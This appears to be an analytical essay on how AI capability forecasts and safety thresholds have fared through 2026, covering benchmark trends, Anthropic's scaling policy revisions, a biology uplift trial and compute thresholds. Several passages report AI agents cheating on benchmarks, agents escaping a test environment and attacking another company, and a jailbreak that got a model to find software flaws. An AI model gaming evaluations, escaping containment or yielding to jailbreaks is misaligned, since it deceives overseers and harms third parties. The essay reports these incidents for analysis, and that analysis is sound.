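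This counts as a hit, and a better result than most carmakers managed, on a target set eleven months ahead. However, OpenAI itself judged that it had met the target, and its announcement includes many measurements but no threshold for success on any of them. For example, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, which shows how much researchers use agents but not how good the work is.

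Success rates are more informative. OpenAI followed up on 18 November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished an estimated 35 percent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without human help in October, up from 13 percent in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23 to 46 percent. Finishing about a third of the longer tasks alone and needing help with the rest seems to fit the description of an intern.

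The second goal, an automated researcher, is still open, and OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards it. Such a researcher would set its own research questions and need less supervision, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. If the odds of success on day-long tasks keep growing at the rate they did from March to October, agents will complete about 92 percent of them alone by March 2028. But that trend covers tasks that people have already defined. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced in August, so the trend is weak evidence about when agents will choose their own research questions.

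### How AI 2027 has done so far

The most detailed dated ladder is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company has a superhuman coder by March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by September and superintelligence around the end of the year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so the scenario is not quite a forecast.

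None of those milestones is due yet, but the scenario also contains many smaller predictions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has compared these with events three times.

| Assessment | Progress compared with the scenario | What the group inferred |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
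| August 2026 | 70–90% of the predicted pace | Automated coding in mid-2027, at 75% of the pace |
| November 2026 | AI's speed-up of AI research five months ahead | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

If progress runs at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, twelve months of the scenario take about eighteen and a half months, a schedule slippage of 54 percent. At 90 percent of the pace, the slippage is 11 percent.

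AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the scenario's forecasts were much more accurate on some measures than on others. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5 percent, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

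The improvement by August may be partly an artefact, because the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had done very badly. The update described the narrative's early-2026 section, on coding automation, as "very on-point", but the next section as more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

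An older forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was wrong about the same kinds of claims. Nardo (2026) reviewed it in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and concluded that the technical claims had held up but most of the political and cultural ones had not.

The November assessment depends on a single quantity, how much AI is speeding up progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 percent. However, METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere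 from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end of that range reality would be much less far ahead of the scenario.

The group's own dates have moved back and forth. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected superhuman coders to arrive later than in the scenario, noted that three of the scenario's authors moved towards its view during 2025 and two of them moved back in early 2026. In one quarter Kokotajlo brought his median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Updating on evidence is sensible, but when a date moves by more than a year between updates, any single version of it is a poor basis for planning.

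It may also be hard to tell whether the milestones have been met when their predicted dates arrive. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as an AI that a company would rather keep, while firing every human researcher, than have the world's best researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders will have to infer whether the milestone has been reached.

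Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive even sooner, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6 percent.

### Mathematics came early

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, was about 5 percent when that tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on it in September 2026.

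Few people expected this. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, and he was more bullish than most of the forecasting panel he had joined. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares these and other forecasts with what happened. The FrontierMath results it reports differ from those for Tier 4 and are probably for the easier tiers. The table adds one forecast from a 2025 survey that the AI Futures Project cites.

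| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
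| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (survey of AI researchers) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median answer that more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave in December 2024. Less than two years later, OpenAI published an apparent solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. If the solution is correct, the schedule slippage is about minus 94 percent, where minus 100 is the lowest possible figure. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

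OpenAI was also too cautious. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

Part of the error comes from reading percentages as if they measured distance. Suppose the odds of solving a Tier 4 problem grew by a constant factor each month. Going from 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months then requires a factor of about 1.6:

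1. The score goes from 5 to 10 percent in the first seven weeks or so.
2. A forecaster who extends that gain in a straight line expects 97.6 percent after 29 months.
3. The score actually speeds up through the middle of the range and gets there in 14.

Near the top of a benchmark's scale, the same mistake leads people to overestimate progress, because each further point takes longer than the last. This may be why forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, since models already scored above 70 percent on it. Todd names this as one of his two errors. The other was assuming that progress, which sped up in 2024, might soon return to its older, slower trend.

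### Did the levels arrive in order?

If a level counts as reached when its first convincing example appears, OpenAI's ladder has had the right order so far. Chatbots became popular in 2022, the reasoning model o1 appeared in 2024, agents that could use a web browser followed in 2025, and AI solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026. Kokotajlo predicted the early part of this sequence in 2021, with chatbots followed by models that write notes to themselves and then by agents.

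But narrow innovators are much older. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments to test them and made new discoveries by 2009, though it couldn't hold a conversation. Like the Level 4 airport shuttle, Adam reached a high level in a very small domain. King wouldn't count every recent success, because he thinks a language model that writes a research paper is not necessarily an AI scientist.

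The predicted order of the levels looks less accurate if a level counts only once AI can do it reliably. OpenAI's Level 3 requires agents that can work for days, but in October 2026 its agents failed or needed help on about two-thirds of day-long research tasks. By that standard, Level 4 results arrived before anyone had completed Level 3.

Agents also often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and evaluations seldom detect or penalise this, according to Lassiter and Bent. An ability scale doesn't measure this cheating, just as an SAE level doesn't measure how safely a car drives. Cheating doesn't make a model less able to prove a theorem, so it isn't evidence that the scale's levels are in the wrong order.

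Cheating matters a great deal for Level 5, however, because an organisation's work consists of many tasks that depend on each other. Even a small chance of cheating on each task adds up over a long chain, as errors do in a quantum computer, so a single brilliant proof is poor evidence that an AI organisation is close.

A level that averaged a system's uneven abilities would also be a poor summary. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated in November that its agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves a model to users. The midpoint, 52 percent, is far from both rates. DeepMind's ladder handles uneven abilities better than OpenAI's because it can rate a system as superhuman at one thing and only competent at most others.

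AI research is an example of how uneven AI's capability profile can be. It requires "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers.

Taste had therefore reached expert level on one test, while agents still needed help with much ordinary engineering. But somebody had to set the test's tasks, and choosing the questions is a large part of what OpenAI has promised for 2028.

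### Why AI was early when cars were late

Companies and outside researchers both expected privately owned self-driving cars too soon, but in forecasting AI they have mostly erred in opposite directions. Todd finds that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

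AI forecasts do not always underestimate the pace of progress. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 year-ahead predictions it has graded. Its hit rate of 48 percent is better than the 38 percent that Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts up to ten years ahead, but its forecasters looked only a year ahead and graded their own predictions.

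The most important difference from self-driving cars is probably that one success is enough in some fields, so the rare hard cases that delayed the cars hardly matter there. If a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one proof in 300 independent attempts, and proof-checking software can discard the failures. A car that completes 99 percent of its trips safely will have about three accidents in 300 trips, and those can't be undone.

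They matter again when someone wants to rely on the AI. OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. If agents did 80 percent of a project instantly, the project would still take a fifth of the original time.

People also need time to learn how to use what already exists. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using agents worth more than $600 a day, while researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Use is likely to be even more uneven outside the company that builds the agents. In the wider economy, AI was assisting with only 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, and Todd sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

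Adoption has lagged behind ability but not behind forecasts, since that 5.7 percent was above the 4 percent most forecasters had expected. Revenue has grown faster still. *AI 2027* had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A 2024 essay had sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* rated that claim well behind schedule, putting OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 billion or more in spring 2026 and Anthropic's at $19–20 billion. By July their combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion.

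The next delay may be deliberate. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are that they can monitor their models, and hopes voluntary slowdowns become common. Since August the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so a long pause would make them impossible to score. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 has no such condition, so it will count as a wrong forecast even if the company misses the date because it slowed down for safety.

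## Have AI safety thresholds taken effect at the right time?

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons probably took effect early, which was reasonable given what the company could know at the time. Thresholds based on computing power are starting to miss capable models. The US government forced two models off the market in June 2026 without citing any published threshold.

A capability threshold is a stated AI ability that requires specified safeguards once a model has it, or once the developer can't rule out that it does. The threshold isn't tied to a date, so a wrong forecast doesn't by itself make the safeguards late. But someone has to recognize when a model has the ability, which has proved difficult.

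### From a named ability to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one works roughly like this:

1. The company names an ability. Here, the AI can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
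2. Researchers test the model. Quick tests ask it questions about virology or laboratory methods. Slower ones compare people who attempt laboratory work with and without AI.
3. People judge whether the results show the ability, or at least fail to rule it out. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on its risk assessments.
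4. The company applies safeguards. These include classifiers (AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), rules about which trusted users may bypass them, and protection against theft of the model.

Only the tests produce numbers, but whether a safety threshold takes effect depends on a judgement made after them. As with Californian driving permits, the company supplies much of the evidence about whether the rule applies to it.

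Anthropic originally planned to specify in advance which tests would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. In October 2024 it dropped that plan because its most accurate tests changed too often, and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. This made it easier to use new evidence, but harder for an outsider to establish that the company had failed to act when a model reached the threshold.

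OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) follow much the same steps.

| Company | Thresholds | Abilities or risks covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | Known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI, automated research | Company plans, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
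| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, loss of control | A review of the safety case before release, and for some AI-research abilities before large-scale internal use |

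A safeguard required only at release can come too late if the danger arises inside the company, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) added a review before staff start using a research model, as well as one before release.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, reaching a threshold could require Anthropic to stop training or deploying a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, this meant pausing if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. Semafor called this arrangement a "binary trigger".

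Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.
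- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had described its strictest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

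Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but these depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections match theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

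*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, and stopping alone might achieve little, but the company already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause, although a promise to pause is most useful when pausing is hard.

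### Biology: safeguards first, evidence later

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. Anthropic had not shown that the model could help a novice build a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the risk was high.

About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed ASL-3's security requirements so that they no longer covered protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main biological danger was many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) than from theft. That is plausible, but a company can meet a requirement on time by reducing it just before it applies.

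Better evidence came nine months later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

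| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close (P = 0.059). The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

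So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result for the core tasks is compatible with AI making success from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

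The participants matched Anthropic's threshold reasonably well, since most were undergraduates and 82 percent came from scientific or technical fields. But the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and combining the tasks into one project. It also didn't cover chemical weapons, which the threshold includes. The results can't show what newer models can do, or how much AI helps people already skilled enough to spot its mistakes. Hong and colleagues warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

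### Forecasters were wrong in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and biosecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it reported that most expected this after 2030. The institute had existing models tested and found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently reached that level in April 2025, at least five years ahead of those forecasts.

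Forecasts for the laboratory trial erred in the opposite direction. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, or about nine and 21 people. In the trial, five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass the written virology test and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the laboratory. A threshold based on that test would have taken effect in April 2025, but the trial's results would not have triggered one that required a clear gain in the laboratory. The choice of test can therefore shift the date a threshold takes effect by more than a year, even if everybody agrees which ability matters.

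Experts in the institute's survey gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team on the virology test. The trial gives some reason to doubt that a test score should raise the estimate fivefold, at least for novices. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can ask AI better questions.

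### Was the first step premature?

If the standard is proof that AI helps novices, Anthropic acted too early in May 2025. The trial included the model that prompted the safeguards and found no significant gain on the core tasks. The safeguards also had a downside, because a classifier that blocks dangerous questions will sometimes block a legitimate biologist.

But the threshold was meant to apply when Anthropic couldn't rule the ability out, and in May 2025 it couldn't. Waiting for the trial would have left the model without those safeguards for nine months, and the trial didn't rule the ability out either. By the time Hong and colleagues published, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. As long as companies release new models every few months, results from long trials will keep arriving after newer models are out.

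Applying the safeguards too late would also do far more damage than applying them too early. If it would do 1,000 times as much (an invented figure), the safeguards are worthwhile when there is more than about a one in 1,000 chance that the model has the ability. No trial of 153 people could show that the chance is lower than that. Anthropic later reported that ASL-3 had been feasible at reasonable cost, which makes the early start easier to defend.

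The same argument could justify almost any precaution against a large enough imagined catastrophe, so it needs some evidence that the danger is realistic. Here, the models' scores on biology tests provided that evidence.

By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower weapons threshold, according to the model's *System Card*. This doesn't show how early the first safeguards were, because nobody has established when a model first gained the ability. The threshold also doesn't quantify "significant" help, so even a precise estimate of a 1.4-fold gain wouldn't have settled whether a model had reached it.

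The higher threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Since May 2026, Anthropic has defined the threshold as crossed when AI can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

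A direct test would be almost impossible because nobody can ask teams to design a new pandemic weapon with and without AI, and there are too few specialists for a large comparison. Anthropic has to infer the answer from safer tasks, so its judgement about Mythos 5.2 is harder to check than its judgement about the lower threshold.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research took effect differently. A model could meet it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company as a whole could also meet it if AI progress doubled in speed and seemed likely to accelerate further, and the doubling was plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research.

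Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a model's effective computing power normally grows ninefold each year, because the amount of computing triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in one year.

This proved difficult to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, a steady overall pace of progress doesn't count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

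Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces what happened next through Anthropic's filings for its share offering:

- On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

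Anthropic's threshold may have taken effect about four months late. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

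The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement uncertainty, so no one could have identified the exact day the measure reached 2. Acting on expectations makes sense here because benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. But the trigger then depends on forecasts, and Anthropic has redacted some of them, so outsiders can't fully check the reasons for the decision.

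It isn't clear which duties this finding triggered. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but the company doesn't think Mythos 5.2 has crossed it, and the filing doesn't identify the future models it refers to.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A threshold was once meant to trigger this kind of step. But Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, so the decision isn't evidence that a threshold triggered it.

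### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these judgements by using compute thresholds. A rule with a compute threshold applies when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety report at release. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk |

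In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. If he counts operations as the Californian law does, with later fine-tuning included, those models fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but another company might not.

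Better algorithms are the main reason. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls quickly:

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
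| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A model just above California's threshold would have an equally capable successor below the EU's threshold about 15 months later. Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much training compute, by training a small model on a large one's outputs or by letting a model reason for longer during use.

A compute threshold also doesn't measure what a model can do. A biology model could be dangerous with far less training compute than a general chatbot, and a large model may exceed the threshold without being able to do anything new.

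The best argument for compute thresholds is that they work well as a first filter, as AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but it can test the model's abilities only after training has begun. The threshold also exempts small companies and universities, which can't afford such large training runs. Regulators can then examine the models above the threshold and base the safeguards on what those models can do.

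This defence works only if the filter rarely misses a dangerous model, because a missed model may never reach the second stage. Falling computation requirements cause the filter to miss dangerous models, which is a more serious error than checking safe ones unnecessarily. The EU's law partly addresses both errors, since the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a serious risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not one. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

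Compute is also harder for outsiders to measure than supporters of compute thresholds sometimes suggest. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator with access to company records could check the real figure, but a journalist or a rival company usually can't.

### The June 2026 export controls

The US government also had a compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and ruled out using that framework to create mandatory licences.

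Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known export-control action of its kind.

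No public evidence shows that either model had crossed a published threshold. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to find software flaws. It replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence against its account.

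Anthropic's own thresholds wouldn't have settled the dispute, because none of the four covers cyberattacks. The company had put cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 without a cyberattack threshold. The dispute was also about whether those safeguards worked, which a capability threshold doesn't measure.

MeriTalk reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely. The Free Press Journal reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic restored access on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

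Acting without a threshold lets officials respond to a danger that nobody had listed. Even Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile analysis, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But without a stated criterion, nobody can say whether the order came too early, too late or at the right time. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approach "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

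Other companies still adjusted their plans. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

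## How can a threshold work when the expected timeline is wrong?

A threshold can work even when the forecast is wrong, if tests detect a capability before it becomes dangerous and the safeguards are ready by then. But deciding how often to test and how early to start building safeguards still requires an estimate of how fast the capability is growing.

Such a threshold is usually an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't. People who expect X next year and people who think it will never arrive can both accept this, because the sceptics think the promise will require little more than some testing.

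Karnofsky also suggests that companies forecast when X will arrive, so they can put enough people to work on Y. A wrong forecast can still do harm, because if Y takes two years to build and X arrives in one, the company has to pause or break its promise.

### METR's time horizon

A measure that rises gradually gives more warning than a test that a model simply passes or fails. The best-known one for AI is the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

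1. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. It runs each model six times on every task.
3. It fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

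OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, so β is about 0.8. On that curve, it has a 23 percent chance of completing a ten-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by software, and the human times are those of somebody new to the project.

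The Claude values in the next table come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's from *METR Benchmarking* (Metavert), and GPT-6 Astra's from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR revised its tasks in January and November 2026, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
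| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (plausible range 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the longest horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days when measured from 2023. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months.

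Forecasts based on this trend have been wrong in both directions. ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, more than three times what GPT-5 achieved. *AI 2027* was further off. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read its graph as showing an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

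Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, then erred the other way. In January 2026 she forecast a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half of the 24 hours within weeks, and in March she raised her forecast to over 100 hours. Measured against a working week of about 40 hours, her first forecast now looks too low and her second too high. At the current pace, an error of a factor of 2.5 amounts to about five months.

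### When the tasks run out

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite take a person 16 hours or more, and METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that take more than eight hours at least once each. METR's David Rein called the result "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. GPT-5.6 Sol later cheated so often that METR didn't consider any of its three estimates for the model robust.

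METR responded in November with a harder suite of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult. The times humans need to complete the new tasks are mostly estimates. The suite also includes work that needs judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR could use. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

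Longer tasks may fix the measure only temporarily. Cotra points out that people can split a month's work into pieces much more easily than an hour's, so a model that can do 80-hour tasks might manage far larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Beyond that point, human hours may be a poor measure of difficulty. One of her colleagues has proposed counting the calendar time a large team would need instead.

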